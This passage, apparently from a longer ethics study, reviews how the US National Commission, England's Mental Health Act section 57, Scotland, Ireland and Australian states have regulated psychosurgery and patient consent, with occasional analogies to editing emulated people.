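Much of the remaining evidence was the patients' own satisfaction. Their enthusiasm is good evidence about suffering, since people know whether constant dread has gone. It is weaker evidence about what else they lost, because an operation that removes a concern may also remove any regret over losing it. For the same reason, Ana would give her engineer an excellent rating. To detect such a loss, an examiner would need to record what a patient cares about before the change and afterwards question people who know the patient well. Teuber's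 team had the right design for this with the 18 patients they saw before surgery, but they used it mainly to compare test scores.

### The public hearing

The Commission held a public hearing on 11 June 1976 and heard everyone who asked to speak. Valenstein and Teuber submitted their reports that month, so most witnesses were probably relying on the older literature. The witnesses disagreed most sharply about whether psychosurgery was still experimental.

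Charles Fager, speaking for the two main neurosurgical associations, said that neurosurgeons no longer regarded the stereotactic operations as experimental because the benefits far outweighed the risks. Richard Thompson and John Flynn, speaking for a division of the American Psychological Association, replied that neither animal research nor the results in patients made a convincing case. Valenstein's grades support Thompson and Flynn. Even if a surgeon had seen many patients recover, articles without tests or comparison groups could not show that the operation was responsible.

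Congressman Louis Stokes wanted to prohibit psychosurgery in federally supported health facilities. He said there had been no successful operations and many failures, and cited three people with poor results. That claim was too strong, since both research teams found patients who were much better and glad of the surgery. He also argued that psychosurgery could leave people unable to seek redress for it. Judging an operation by the patient's satisfaction raises the same difficulty.

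Kenneth Heilman, speaking for the International Neuropsychological Society, said he knew of no stroke, tumour or injury that had improved a person's thinking, and that surgery that removes brain tissue always causes some defect. Supporters could accept this and still argue that relief from severe depression justified a small defect. Heilman's society was almost evenly divided over whether surgery that made emotions less intense could be acceptable. The Society for Neuroscience surveyed its members, and 73% of respondents wanted psychosurgery available to certain patients with proper safeguards, but only about a third of members responded.

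Ayub Ommaya, a government neurosurgeon speaking for himself, thought controlled trials would be difficult and perhaps impossible. Gabe Kaimowitz, who had brought the Detroit case, told the Commission that it had too little data to recommend anything. He expected surgeons to hide their experiments until they succeeded, or to describe them as treatment for pain or epilepsy. The Commission's "primary purpose" test could not fully prevent this, because evidence of the purpose would still come mainly from the surgeon.

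The Commission found "at least tentative evidence" that some forms of psychosurgery helped with some disorders, and it refused to recommend a ban. This finding was more careful than "more than half", although Annas complained that it did not identify which operations helped which patients. Patricia King, a law professor on the Commission, accepted that readers might take the report as a stronger endorsement than the members had intended. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare read it that way the following year, when it wrote that psychosurgery "has positive results and rarely has negative side effects".

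Annas also thought better evidence would bring a new danger. If psychosurgery reliably changed behaviour, officials would be tempted to use it on prisoners, dissidents and anyone else they found troublesome. He wanted rules about such uses in place before anyone proved that psychosurgery worked. The same argument applies to an operator who discovers how to remove an emulated worker's attachments without affecting her skills.

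## The Commission's recommendations and what became of them

The National Commission finished its psychosurgery report in March 1977, and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published it for comment that May. In eight recommendations, the Commission asked that outsiders approve every operation in advance, with extra approvals for patients who were confined, very young or unable to decide for themselves. None of the recommendations could take effect unless the Department or Congress acted.

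### Why the Commission refused a ban

Some of the people who had argued to the Commission for a ban feared that officials would use psychosurgery for political or social control, and others thought the operations were dangerous and did not work.

The Commission agreed that surgeons should operate only to treat the individual patient, but it believed that safeguards could prevent misuse. It judged safety from its two outcome studies, which it thought rebutted "any presumption that all forms of psychosurgery are unsafe and ineffective".

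Even limited evidence could support that modest claim, because a ban on every operation is hard to defend if even one of them helps people whom nothing else has helped. The Commission also found too little evidence to call any of the operations "accepted practice", so it wanted each one reviewed. It had less reason to be confident about the safeguards, because Oregon's board and California's committees were only a few years old and Oregon's board had seen hardly any cases.

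### More approvals for patients with less freedom

Every operation had to take place at a hospital with an institutional review board, the kind of committee that already approved research on people, and the Department had to approve that board specifically for psychosurgery. The board had to find that the surgeon was competent, the operation suited the patient, doctors would examine the patient properly before and after it, and the patient had given informed consent. Further requirements depended on who the patient was.

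| Patient | Hospital review board | National board | Court | Who consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with capacity, living outside an institution | Yes | No | No | The patient |
| Adult with capacity, living voluntarily in a mental institution | Yes | Must find "demonstrable benefit" | No | The patient |
| Adult who is a prisoner, committed against their will, under guardianship or without capacity | Yes | Must find "demonstrable benefit" | Yes | The patient, or a guardian if the patient lacks capacity and does not object |
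| Child | Yes | Must find good reason to expect benefit in children | Yes | Both parents if available, or a guardian |

A subcommittee that included a neurosurgeon, a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a psychologist would review the medical questions. It had to be satisfied that other treatments had been given a fair trial, but a patient did not have to continue a therapy that had become too risky or was unlikely to help. This was more humane than Oregon's requirement that doctors first attempt all conventional therapies. One of the Commission's research teams had suggested that surgery might be less risky than long-term ECT, so making a patient try every alternative first could do more harm than the operation.

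The full board would review the patient's consent, usually without knowing the patient's name. No member had to meet the patient unless the board called a hearing or the patient demanded one. Annas feared that the boards would become rubber stamps, and he wanted every patient to appear in person. A meeting would at least reveal when a patient plainly misunderstood the operation. But in Detroit, Slovenko's committee approved an unsound consent even though he had met John Doe.

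Before surgeons could operate on a prisoner or anyone living in a mental institution, a national psychosurgery advisory board had to find that the procedure had shown benefit for the patient's disorder. The Commission wanted surgeons to test an operation on people living freely before offering it to people in institutions. The board could rely on results from those free patients, or from confined patients who had undergone the operation before 1977 or abroad. If neither was feasible, it could accept a persuasive scientific argument that the procedure was likely to work.

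That last option was a serious gap. As Gold had noted, few severely violent patients live freely, so surgeons might have nobody outside an institution on whom to test an operation for violence. They could then argue on scientific grounds for operating on institutionalized patients, much as Rodin had in Detroit.

Court approval came last, after approval by the national board and the hospital board, and the patient had to have a lawyer. The patient's representative would bring the case, whereas in California the prison warden did. The board and the judge had to make sure nobody had promised a prisoner parole or a shorter sentence in return for consent. A guardian who consented could not have ties to the institution confining the patient or to the hospital performing the surgery.

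Both the hospital review and the surgery had to take place somewhere administratively independent of the institution that confined the patient, so that the staff who had to manage a difficult patient would not also decide whether to operate on him. The rule may not have gone far enough, since Doe lived in one Michigan state hospital and would have had surgery at another, and the same state director oversaw both. Emulated people would need a stricter version, because an operator could control both the computers on which Ana lives and the tools for editing her.

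The Commission recommended that no adult have surgery over their own objection, even if a court had found them incompetent and a guardian had consented. Someone who cannot weigh the risks of an operation may still be able to refuse it. The Commission accepted the risk that a patient would refuse because of a delusion that surgery could relieve. The rule also gives little protection to patients who never object because they are mute or deeply apathetic. Their protection depends on the guardian and the reviewers.

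The Commission had seen no data supporting operations on children, but it did not want to deny them a future treatment that might be safer than years of other therapy. The national board would need enough evidence from animals and adults to believe the procedure would help children with the same disorder. A "mature minor", a child with some capacity for rational judgment, could veto the operation. Younger children could not, though the hospital board had to consider their feelings. Annas thought parents should not be able to consent, since the Commission had found no evidence that psychosurgery had ever helped a child.

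The other four recommendations covered records, research and enforcement. Surgeons would have to report every operation to the Department, as doctors already reported certain infectious diseases to the states, and the Department would send Congress a summary each year. The Commission encouraged the Department to support studies of particular operations. Annas objected that Congress had set up the Commission to protect research subjects, not to promote research. Sanctions for breaking the rules could go as far as withholding federal funds.

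Finally, the Commission asked Congress to ensure that all psychosurgery complied with the Department's rules, and to keep it out of federal agencies not mainly concerned with health care or research. That would have excluded the Justice Department, whose crime agency had funded the Boston group.

### Access for people in confinement

The Commission knowingly departed from Kaimowitz. It agreed with the Michigan judges that life in an institution can weaken a person's ability to choose freely, but it thought it unfair to exclude every prisoner and confined patient because of a presumption that no evidence could rebut. It argued that people should not lose access to a potentially useful treatment simply because they are confined or cannot consent. M. Hunter Brown, the California surgeon, had made a similar complaint in his written testimony and suggested that a neutral ombudsman could settle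 the doubts about consent.

It is unfair to keep a prisoner from a useful treatment, but this argument is weaker when the operation is a dangerous experiment, because exclusion then protects him. The Commission had not studied any patients committed against their will or the operation planned for Doe. Annas therefore called its dismissal of Kaimowitz "superficial and cavalier".

He was right that the new evidence did not undermine the court's decision about Doe. But the court had limited its ruling to experimental surgery without saying how an operation becomes accepted. The national board would at least have had the job of deciding, although "demonstrable benefit" was a lower standard than acceptance.

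Patricia King, the law professor on the Commission, thought the court's protection should cover more patients. In the dissent that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare printed with the report, she objected that adults living voluntarily in mental institutions could have surgery without a judge's approval. The Commission had assumed that they differed from committed patients in some important way, but it had no data on who they were or how they came to be there. King suggested that some might have agreed to enter an institution in exchange for reduced criminal charges, though she did not claim that this happened often.

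King also thought it "outrageous" to ask hospital review boards to decide whether someone living in an institution had the capacity to consent. She wrote that if she sat on such a board, she would always vote to send the case to court, at least until doctors knew more about the operations and the law of consent was more settled. She saw some merit, though, in the objection that extra reviews could keep patients from treatment.

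Her position was stronger than the majority's. A genuinely voluntary patient would lose some time and privacy to a hearing. Without one, a patient who had entered the institution under pressure could permanently lose brain tissue because a hospital committee had misjudged his consent. The *Aden* judges had expressed similar doubts about voluntary patients a year earlier.

### The Secretary's answer

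Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, had until 21 November 1977 to decide whether to act on the recommendations and to publish his reasons if he decided not to. Under the law, he was to consider what would protect people in research that his Department conducted or sponsored. That research included very little psychosurgery, since nearly all of these operations took place in private practice.

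About a hundred responses had arrived by early August 1977. Annas, who had earlier thought the recommendations were acceptable with some changes, now wanted Califano to send them back to the Commission, or let them lapse if Congress did not extend the Commission's term. Califano's staff also met public interest groups and professional organisations. Most of the public interest groups disliked psychosurgery and urged a ban on operating on children and on people committed to institutions against their will. The leading professional organisations offered to regulate themselves.

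The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published Califano's decision in November 1978, almost a year late. He accepted the professional organisations' offer. The Department had "no clear authority" to regulate surgeons directly, and surgery, unlike drugs and medical devices, had no established procedure for testing whether it was safe and effective. Califano could have asked Congress for the authority, but he thought a new law was not justified because psychosurgery was rare, it was often a last resort, it had good results, and nobody was using it disproportionately on minorities or for social control.

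Some of these reasons were sound, and a few hundred operations a year would hardly justify a large agency. But the Commission wanted independent review precisely because surgeons had not yet proved their procedures. With so few operations, a compulsory register would also have been cheap to run.

Instead, the Department would help the professional organisations form a Joint Committee on Psychosurgery. The committee would write guidelines, set criteria for local review panels, collect results and study how to handle consent from people with limited capacity. Surgeons would take part voluntarily, though the Department expected professional standards, peer pressure and the fear of malpractice suits to make them comply. If this did not work, the Department might seek legislation. It set no deadline and did not define failure, and it was relying on the committee for the data that would show whether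 the voluntary approach had failed.

For operations its own programmes supported, the Department promised binding rules stricter than the Commission had recommended. They would ban psychosurgery on prisoners, children, patients committed against their will, legally incompetent patients and anyone the attending doctor judged unable to consent. The Department conceded that some of these people might benefit most from surgery, but it gave more weight to public concern and to doubts about their consent. It could lift the ban if better evidence or consent procedures emerged.

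These strict rules required the Department to change almost nothing, because its Public Health Service neither performed nor supported psychosurgery, and Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for elderly and poor Americans, paid for few operations, if any. A state prison that paid for operations with other money could have ignored the ban. The Department hoped that states and the Joint Committee would copy its rules, but it could not require them to.

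Califano's Department nevertheless wrote that its plan "implements fully the spirit" of the recommendations. The Commission had wanted independent approval of every operation, but the plan relied on surgeons to seek it voluntarily for private surgery.

### What came into being

Califano's plan replaced the national board and the compulsory register with the voluntary work of the Joint Committee, so neither was created as the Commission had designed it. The promised federal rules almost certainly never took effect. In *Bioethics Commissions*, Gray (1995), who had worked on the Commission's staff, traced what became of its ten reports. He describes considerable regulatory activity before 1981 on the reports about fetuses, children, people in mental institutions and review boards, but does not mention psychosurgery among them. From 1981 to 1992, he found only one citation of the psychosurgery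 report in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. Binding rules based on the report would probably have produced more citations.

In 1993 Gray also questioned former members and staff of the Commission, and 12 of them replied. Seven said that the psychosurgery report was collecting dust, while four thought it had had a critical impact on public policy. Eleven thought the report on fetal research had had such an impact. Those who considered the psychosurgery report a failure complained that it had changed neither public policy nor doctors' decisions. Several others thought its main effect had been to discourage psychosurgery, even though the Commission had refused to recommend a ban.

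The fate of the Joint Committee is less certain. If it ever met, it seems to have achieved little. Seven of the people closest to the report said that the report was collecting dust. They would probably not have said this if the committee had been working and had review panels at the hospitals where surgeons operated, since that would have changed how the surgeons practised.

A national collection of results seems just as unlikely. Congress created the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine to continue the National Commission's work. Its 1982 report, *Protection of Human Subjects*, recommended that review boards routinely collect the number of people in each research project and the number harmed. The government still needed this advice about its own research, so it was poorly placed to track private operations. None of the report's nine recommendations concerned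 psychosurgery.

The lack of a regulator explains much of this outcome. The Department could attach conditions to research it paid for, but it had no such control over private surgeons. In 1980 the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine concluded that the Department could not make even institutions with federal grants apply its rules to research it did not fund. Some of Gray's respondents thought instead that doctors did not regard the National Commission as an authority on psychosurgery, because its expertise was in research and they saw psychosurgery as medical practice. The Commission also had no neurosurgeon or psychiatrist as a member, which probably weakened its standing with doctors.

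But legal authority would not have guaranteed results. The Department had clear power over the research it funded on people in mental institutions, yet it never adopted the rules it proposed based on the Commission's report about these patients. At the end of 1981, it still had not accepted or rejected some recommendations for protecting children and these patients in research. It did not punish any investigator for misconduct in the human research it funded until that year.

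Voluntary regulation can also succeed. Chandler and colleagues describe a review board that psychiatrists and neurosurgeons in the Netherlands formed in the 1970s. It later reviewed Belgian cases as well and has lasted for decades, and the Dutch Health Council praised it as a "good example of self-regulation". The American organisations had also volunteered, at a time when binding rules were still a real possibility. Califano may have removed much of their reason to follow through when he decided not to seek a law.

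The Commission's ideas outlasted its plan. Wong, Mayberg and colleagues (2023) observe in *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that more recent laws in several countries also address which patients may have the surgery, who must approve it independently and what doctors must report. Some of these laws exclude the confined and incapable patients whom the Commission had thought it unfair to shut out. Excluding them will become harder to defend if evidence grows that deep brain stimulation relieves psychiatric illness.

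## Certified consent and tribunal approval in Britain, Ireland and Australia since 1983

While American surgeons remained free to regulate themselves, England and Wales made outside approval compulsory. Under section 57 of the Mental Health Act 1983, only the patient can consent to psychosurgery, and three people from outside the treating team must confirm that the consent is valid. The section covers operations that destroy brain tissue or its functioning to treat mental disorder, but not deep brain stimulation.

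### Why the law covers voluntary patients

The Act's rules on treatment applied mainly to detained patients. In October 1982, on the last day of the Commons debate, the Opposition proposed extending the psychosurgery rules to voluntary patients. Hamilton (1988), in *Chemical castration and consent to treatment*, recounts that the health minister, Kenneth Clarke, accepted the proposal although his officials had just advised him to refuse it. The proposal also covered other treatments that ministers might add later.

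The Royal College of Psychiatrists objected to including those other treatments. Lord Mottistone, speaking for the College, told the House of Lords that only five MPs had been present and that nobody had consulted the profession. He argued that voluntary psychiatric patients should be as free as any other patients to accept treatment without state interference. Seven peers supported him and only the minister opposed him, but the government ordered its members to vote for the change because it feared losing the whole bill.

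Mottistone's principle is much the same as Betty Roe's in *Aden v. Younger*. It is a good principle for most treatments, but weaker for an irreversible operation on people who may be desperate.

### From referral to operation

The Mental Health Act Commission's *13th Biennial Report* (2009) describes a man with OCD who went through the procedure between 2007 and 2009. He was living in hospital but was free to leave, so the original rules would not have protected him. The Commission was the watchdog that appointed the reviewers at the time, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) took over its work in England in April 2009.

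Such a patient first needs the support of the referring psychiatrist, a psychiatrist at the specialist centre and the neurosurgeon. The watchdog then appoints a doctor and two people who are not doctors. This doctor cannot be the clinician responsible for the patient or the person in charge of the operation. All three appointees must certify in writing that the patient can understand the "nature, purpose and likely effects" of the surgery and has consented.

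The two lay appointees have no say in whether the surgery is a good idea. The doctor alone decides that, but must first consult a nurse and another professional who is neither a nurse nor a doctor, such as a psychologist. Both must have been involved in the patient's treatment, and neither can be in charge of it. The doctor can overrule them.

California had given both questions to three doctors. The English arrangement makes better use of people without medical training, who may be as quick as a psychiatrist to notice that a patient is frightened or is agreeing to please someone. But it leaves the judgment about acceptable risk to one doctor. Langley (1998), who had experience as an appointed doctor, notes in *Assessment and certification of neurosurgery for mental disorder* that each of the three English appointees is personally responsible for the decision. All three must certify the consent,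 so any one of them can stop the operation.

Parliament has changed what the doctor certifies. Originally, the doctor had to certify that the treatment should go ahead, given how likely it was to relieve the patient's condition or stop it getting worse. The amendment notes in the *Mental Health Act 1983* (1983) show that since November 2008 the doctor has had to certify only that the treatment is "appropriate", considering the disorder and all the other circumstances. The doctor can now consider more, such as who will look after the patient afterwards, but the test no longer specifically requires the doctor to consider the chance of benefit.

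The patient can withdraw his consent at any time before the treatment is complete. If he loses the ability to understand the treatment before then, the law treats him as having withdrawn consent. These rules appear in *Part IV Consent to Treatment*, which also contains section 57 of the Act.

The panel readily approved the man's operation, a capsulotomy in Cardiff. Afterwards he was preparing to move into supported housing, which had seemed very unlikely before surgery. The panel also approved a capsulotomy for a woman with depression and intrusive thoughts, but funding problems delayed it and she eventually had it privately. Both still had some symptoms, and both described the change as having a life again. Two patients' accounts cannot show how often the operation works, though other people could at least observe the man's move out of hospital.

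### Exceptions for urgent treatment

Section 62 lifts these requirements when treatment is immediately necessary for one of four reasons:

- To save the patient's life.
- To prevent a serious deterioration, if the treatment is not irreversible.
- To relieve serious suffering, if the treatment is neither irreversible nor hazardous.
- To stop the patient from being violent or a danger to himself or others, if the treatment is neither irreversible nor hazardous and interferes with him as little as possible.

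These exceptions would almost never permit a lesion operation. Surgeons offer such operations for illnesses that have lasted years, so they could rarely show that one was immediately necessary to save a life. The exception for violence, which might have covered an operation like the one planned for John Doe, excludes brain surgery because the surgery is hazardous.

However, the definition of "irreversible" covers only treatments with *unfavourable* irreversible consequences, physical or psychological. A surgeon who expected a lesion to have only good effects could argue that it was not irreversible in this sense, and then try to use the exception for serious deterioration. The exceptions would be much wider for an emulated person like Ana, because an edit need not carry any physical hazard, and an operator who considered it an improvement could deny that its consequences were unfavourable.

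### How far the certifiers may go

The main court case on certification concerned drug treatment, not brain surgery. Regulations had extended section 57 to the surgical implantation of hormones to reduce male sexual drive, a category that Mental Health Law Online's *MHA 1983 s57* still listed in 2011. A psychiatrist, Gerald Silverman, was treating a man who had committed sexual offences against children and wanted help to stop. After two drugs failed, Silverman turned to goserelin, a prostate cancer drug that lowers testosterone, and asked the Mental Health Act Commission whether he could continue the treatment.

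The Commission at first replied that he could not, because the patient was living outside hospital and there was no nurse or other professional to consult. But its chairman wrote that the commissioners accepted that the patient understood the treatment and consented to it. Three months later the medical commissioner decided that the patient did not understand the treatment, because the patient thought the drug acted mainly on his testes, when it acted first on his brain.

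The patient took the Commission to court and won in May 1988, in a case usually cited as *ex parte X*. The judges held that a patient could understand a treatment without knowing its precise physiology, and they called the medical commissioner's change of mind "irrational". They also said that, under the wording then in force, a doctor had to refuse a treatment that was unlikely to help, but could weigh the benefit against the disadvantages if it was likely to help. Here the drug seemed to have helped already, and the commissioner should have discussed any remaining objections with Silverman before refusing.

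The ruling on understanding was sensible. Few patients could explain how a capsulotomy relieves OCD, and surgeons do not fully know either. A patient needs to understand what may happen to him, including the chance that he will care less about things that matter to him now. Under a stricter test, certifiers could refuse anyone by asking a hard enough question. The judges still allowed the appointed doctor to refuse a treatment that worked, provided he considered the relevant factors and gave the treating doctor a chance to respond.

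They also held that section 57 had never applied, because goserelin was not strictly a hormone and doctors did not implant it surgically. The ruling freed the patient from a committee he did not want, but it removed a protection from others. Hamilton reports that a different appointed doctor soon approved goserelin for a detained man under the ordinary rules for medication, which allow treatment without consent. The Mental Health Act Commission later complained that deep brain stimulation also fell outside section 57, so doctors could in theory have given it to a detained patient who refused it.

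### How many operations the panels approved

Psychosurgery was already declining in England before the Act. Government figures given to Parliament (Hansard, 1986) show 66 operations in National Health Service hospitals in 1979, 58 in 1981 and 37 in 1983. In 1984, the first full year under section 57, there were 10. The number rose to 21 in 1985, so part of the drop was probably a delay while doctors and reviewers got used to the new review procedure. None of the patients from 1981 to 1985 was under 15.

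Figures for later years come from Hansard (2002), the Mental Health Act Commission and CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2013/14* (2015).

| Period | Cases considered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1985 | 38 | 31 operations, 7 refusals |
| 1997 to 1999 | 17 | All certified, though one patient then withdrew |
| 1999 to 2001 | 9 | All certified |
| 2007 to 2009 | 2 | Both certified |
| 2009/10 to 2013/14 | 16 | 7 certified |

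The panels certified all 28 cases in the three middle rows, perhaps because they approved whatever surgeons proposed, or perhaps because doctors referred only patients they expected to pass. The last row makes the first explanation less likely. Referrals rose from none in 2010/11 to seven in 2013/14, yet panels certified only two a year from 2011/12 onwards.

Panels refused only some of the nine uncertified cases. In others, the patient asked for a different treatment or the doctors agreed to try something else first. Panels refused mainly because the patient lacked capacity. Some reviews also showed the patient's own doctors that they had not tried every alternative. The CQC considered this proof that the panels were useful. It is better evidence than a count of refusals, because a patient who gets an overlooked treatment may never need the operation.

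CQC also worried that some hospitals performing the surgery were taking patients who had no continuing link with a mental health service near home. Without that link, there might be nobody to explore other treatments properly beforehand or follow the patient up afterwards.

By then very few places offered psychosurgery. Freeman (1997), in *Neurosurgery for mental disorder in the UK*, counted seven centres, each doing a very small number of operations. They used different operations for the same conditions and had no common standard for choosing patients or following them up. Only two centres remained a few years later, according to Christmas and colleagues (2004) in *Neurosurgery for mental disorder*. Dundee performed 33 procedures between 1990 and 2001, and Cardiff performed 39 between January 1994 and June 2000.

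### Approving surgery on weak evidence

An appointed doctor has to confirm that a patient understands the likely effects of an operation, which is difficult when nobody has measured those effects well. Langley reported that established British centres found improvement in 50% to 60% of patients, but without comparing them with similar patients who had no surgery. Matched comparisons for the older, cruder operations had "essentially negative" results. He concluded that the evidence was weaker than doctors would normally accept for a new drug.

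The problem was worse at a new centre. Suppose its surgeons have operated on 25 people without a serious complication. Langley uses the rule of dividing three by the number of operations to explain that the true risk could still be as high as 12%. At that risk, 25 operations in a row would go without a serious complication about 4% of the time (0.88^25), so the surgeons may have been lucky. A patient told only that nothing has gone wrong so far would have a poor idea of the danger.

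Langley also argued that values matter more when the odds are close to even. If an operation helped nine patients in ten, most people in severe distress would probably accept it. At five or six in ten, much depends on how the patient feels about the possible losses, and he found that doctors rarely considered this consciously. This is a reason to consider the patient's priorities when deciding whether surgery is appropriate, although the law gives that decision to a doctor.

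He wanted new centres to describe their exact technique and selection criteria, and to report complications as they occurred and improvements at three months and a year. His most useful proposal was to follow patients whom a panel had approved but who, for incidental reasons, never had the operation. Their progress would show how often supposedly hopeless cases recover without surgery, which the American studies of the 1970s could not establish. Very few patients would have fitted this description, but even a handful of recoveries would have been informative.

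The Act gives the watchdog limited help in collecting such results. A detained patient's treating clinician must report when renewing the detention. Voluntary patients have no detention to renew, so a report is due only if the watchdog demands one.

### What the 2025 Act changes

The *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) keeps section 57's requirements for consent and three certifiers, along with its exceptions for urgent treatment. The appointed doctor will also have to certify that the person in charge of the surgery made the decision properly. That person must evaluate the available alternatives, help the patient take part in the decision, and consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. They must also consider the relevant views of carers and of anyone the patient has named.

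This brings the patient's priorities into the decision, much as Langley wanted, and makes it harder to refer someone before trying other treatments. The duty makes the patient's values a guide to choosing treatment, but it does not expressly require anyone to consider whether the treatment might change those values.

Another change, less welcome for psychosurgery, will let appointed reviewers interview patients by video or telephone as far as they think appropriate. A telephone call is a poor way to find out whether someone is freely agreeing to brain surgery, because the reviewer cannot see the patient's face or who else is in the room, though it may be enough for a routine question about medication.

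The Act became law on 18 December 2025. The early provisions listed in *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*, a notice on a legal website, took effect by February 2026 and did not include the changes to section 57. *Major amendments to the Mental Health Act come into force*, a summary by the law firm GT Stewart, reports that the government expects full implementation to take eight to ten years.

### When the patient cannot consent

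The strongest objection to section 57 came from Paul Bridges, a psychiatrist at the Geoffrey Knight unit in London, which had carried out more than 1,200 operations over about 25 years. In a letter titled *Is psychosurgery safer than section 57?* (Bridges, 1992), he described Mrs G., a 68-year-old woman who had spent more than a year in an almost continuous depressive stupor. No treatment had worked, though she occasionally improved for a few days and could hold some conversation.

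Bridges asked the Mental Health Act Commission to send a doctor during one of these periods. The Commission replied that three commissioners had to see her while she could consent, and that the unit had to have a date ready for the operation. Her good days were too unpredictable for anyone to arrange this. The unit tried high doses of antidepressants, hoping she would recover enough to decide, but the side effects were intolerable. The Commission eventually agreed to have a doctor ready to visit at short notice. Mrs G. died of a chest infection before the plan could work.

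Her husband had pleaded for the surgery. Before 1983, the unit would have operated on a patient who could no longer consent if she had clearly agreed while capable and her nearest relative was entirely in favour. Under section 57, neither an earlier agreement nor a husband's wishes were sufficient.

Bridges counted two deaths among about 125 patients whom the Commission had considered, one of them a suicide after the reviewers refused to approve surgery. He compared this rate of 1.6% with his unit's surgical death rate of 0.08%, one patient in more than 1,200, and suggested that the law was 20 times more dangerous than the operation. The comparison is unfair because he counted deaths from illness among patients who had no surgery, but only deaths caused by the operation among those who did. Some of his surgical patients presumably also died later by suicide or of infections. The death rates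 also leave out patients who survived with lasting damage.

His argument about Mrs G. does not depend on those figures, though. The unit believed its operation worked particularly well for patients like her, and the rule that protected her from unwanted surgery also denied her any chance of having it. Much of the delay came from the Commission's policy. Section 57 requires three people to certify consent, but it does not require them to visit together or to wait for an operation date. More flexible reviewers might have seen her on a day when she could consent, though under the Act her consent would have lapsed if she had slipped back into stupor before the surgery.

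Scotland has a procedure for patients who cannot consent. Its 1984 Act protected only detained patients, and in 1996 an official working group recommended that surgery remain available only for intractable OCD and mood disorders. Under the Mental Health (Care and Treatment) (Scotland) Act 2003, a patient who can consent needs certificates from an appointed doctor and two lay people, as in England. Surgeons may also operate on a patient who cannot consent but does not object. The doctor and lay appointees must certify both facts, the doctor must find the operation to be in the patient's best interests, and the Court of Session, Scotland's senior civil court, must approve it.

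The National Commission had proposed something similar in 1977. The Scottish rule could have helped Mrs G. She could not have objected, so only the court and the certifiers would have protected her. That is still much more protection than her husband's consent and her surgeon's opinion, and the exception seems reasonable for someone who is otherwise likely to remain in that state until she dies.

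Ireland's Mental Health Act 2001 required both the patient's written consent and authorisation by a tribunal of a lawyer, a psychiatrist and a lay person. The tribunal had to be satisfied that surgery was in the best interests of the patient's health, and the surgeon then had to wait until the time for an appeal had passed. The lay member therefore voted on whether the operation should go ahead, which the English lay appointees cannot do. But the tribunal could not authorise surgery without the patient's consent, so Mrs G. would have been refused it in Ireland, as she was in England.

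Whom these procedures protect also depends on how each law defines mental disorder. Chandler and colleagues note that the Irish definition clearly includes intellectual disability but probably leaves out addiction. The definition in Victoria's Mental Health Act 2014 appeared to exclude both addiction and aggression associated with intellectual disability. An operation to calm an aggressive man with an intellectual disability might therefore have needed a tribunal's approval in Ireland but not in Victoria, although he would be among the patients least able to protect themselves.

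### Tribunals in Victoria and Western Australia

Australian states began creating boards to review psychosurgery after the controversy of the 1970s, when New South Wales held a committee of inquiry into the practice. Victoria set up a Psychosurgery Review Board under its Mental Health Act 1986 and transferred its work to a general Mental Health Tribunal in 2014. Some states have since banned psychosurgery, but Victoria and Western Australia kept it legal under tribunal control.

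In Victoria the patient must consent in writing, and no parent, guardian or other substitute can consent for them. According to the Victorian Department of Health's *Neurosurgery for mental illness*, the treating psychiatrist then applies to the tribunal, which must hear and decide the case within 30 business days. Section 57 sets no such deadline. A time limit matters to people who see surgery as their last hope, and it does not lead to approval by default, because the tribunal must refuse if it is not satisfied.

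The tribunal must be satisfied that the surgery "will benefit the person". It considers how likely the operation is to relieve the illness, what will probably happen without it, which beneficial alternatives are reasonably available, and the expected discomfort, risks and side effects. It must also consider the patient's views about the alternatives and the risks. These factors suggest that the tribunal should judge whether the likely benefit is worth the risk to this patient. The requirement could not be applied literally, because no tribunal could be certain that an operation that helps five or six patients in ten will benefit a particular one.

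Victoria is also stricter than England about reporting results. The psychiatrist must send the state's Chief Psychiatrist a written report on the procedure and its outcome within three months of the operation, and another between nine and twelve months after it. The Chief Psychiatrist collects the data and can ask for more. The requirement also covers voluntary patients. The reports may not be independent, since the psychiatrist who writes them may be the one who applied for approval, but making them compulsory at fixed times makes it harder to report only the successes.

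Western Australia's Mental Health Act 2014 requires its tribunal to make five findings. The patient must have given informed consent. The operation must have clinical merit and be appropriate in the circumstances. Doctors must have tried every reasonably available alternative likely to bring lasting benefit, without enough success. The surgeon must be suitably qualified and experienced, and the hospital must be suitable. The finding about the surgeon matters because, when a centre performs only a few operations a year, a patient may meet every medical criterion and still have an inexperienced surgeon. Section 57 leaves that risk to the appointed doctor's general judgment.

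Western Australia also accepts consent from an advance directive that the patient made while they had capacity. This is close to what the London unit did before 1983, except that the patient has put the decision in writing and a tribunal must approve the operation. Someone with Mrs G.'s illness could agree to surgery during a few lucid days, and her consent would remain valid during her next stupor.

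English law gives advance decisions a narrower role. A valid advance refusal can prevent electroconvulsive therapy once a patient loses capacity, but advance consent cannot authorise psychosurgery. The distinction makes sense because a refusal usually leaves doctors free to try something else, whereas a lesion is permanent, and a patient who has lost capacity can no longer ask questions or respond to new evidence about the risks. Still, a patient's recent and specific agreement is better evidence of what she wants than a relative's guess. Her agreement should carry little weight if it is old or vague, or if she now resists.

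Advance consent would raise a further difficulty for emulated people. Ana might agree, before anyone copied her brain, to whatever edits an operator later thought useful. Once running, she would be a fully capable person who could change her mind. Unlike Mrs G.'s directive, which would record the wishes of someone who could not express them herself, Ana's advance consent would let an operator ignore her current objections.

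## Bans and restrictions since 1975 and the movement of patients and surgeons

In Victoria a tribunal decides each case of psychosurgery, but in neighbouring New South Wales performing it is a crime. People also call three weaker arrangements bans: Japan's psychiatrists passed a resolution against the operations, China limits them to certain diagnoses and approved hospitals, and many countries exclude certain patients, such as children. These arrangements differ in whom they bind and in the consequences of breaking them.

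### Three Australian statutes

Under section 83 of the New South Wales *Mental Health Act 2007* (NSW Legislation, 2007), a person "must not administer to or perform on another person" psychosurgery, insulin coma therapy or deep sleep therapy, in which doctors kept psychiatric patients unconscious with drugs.

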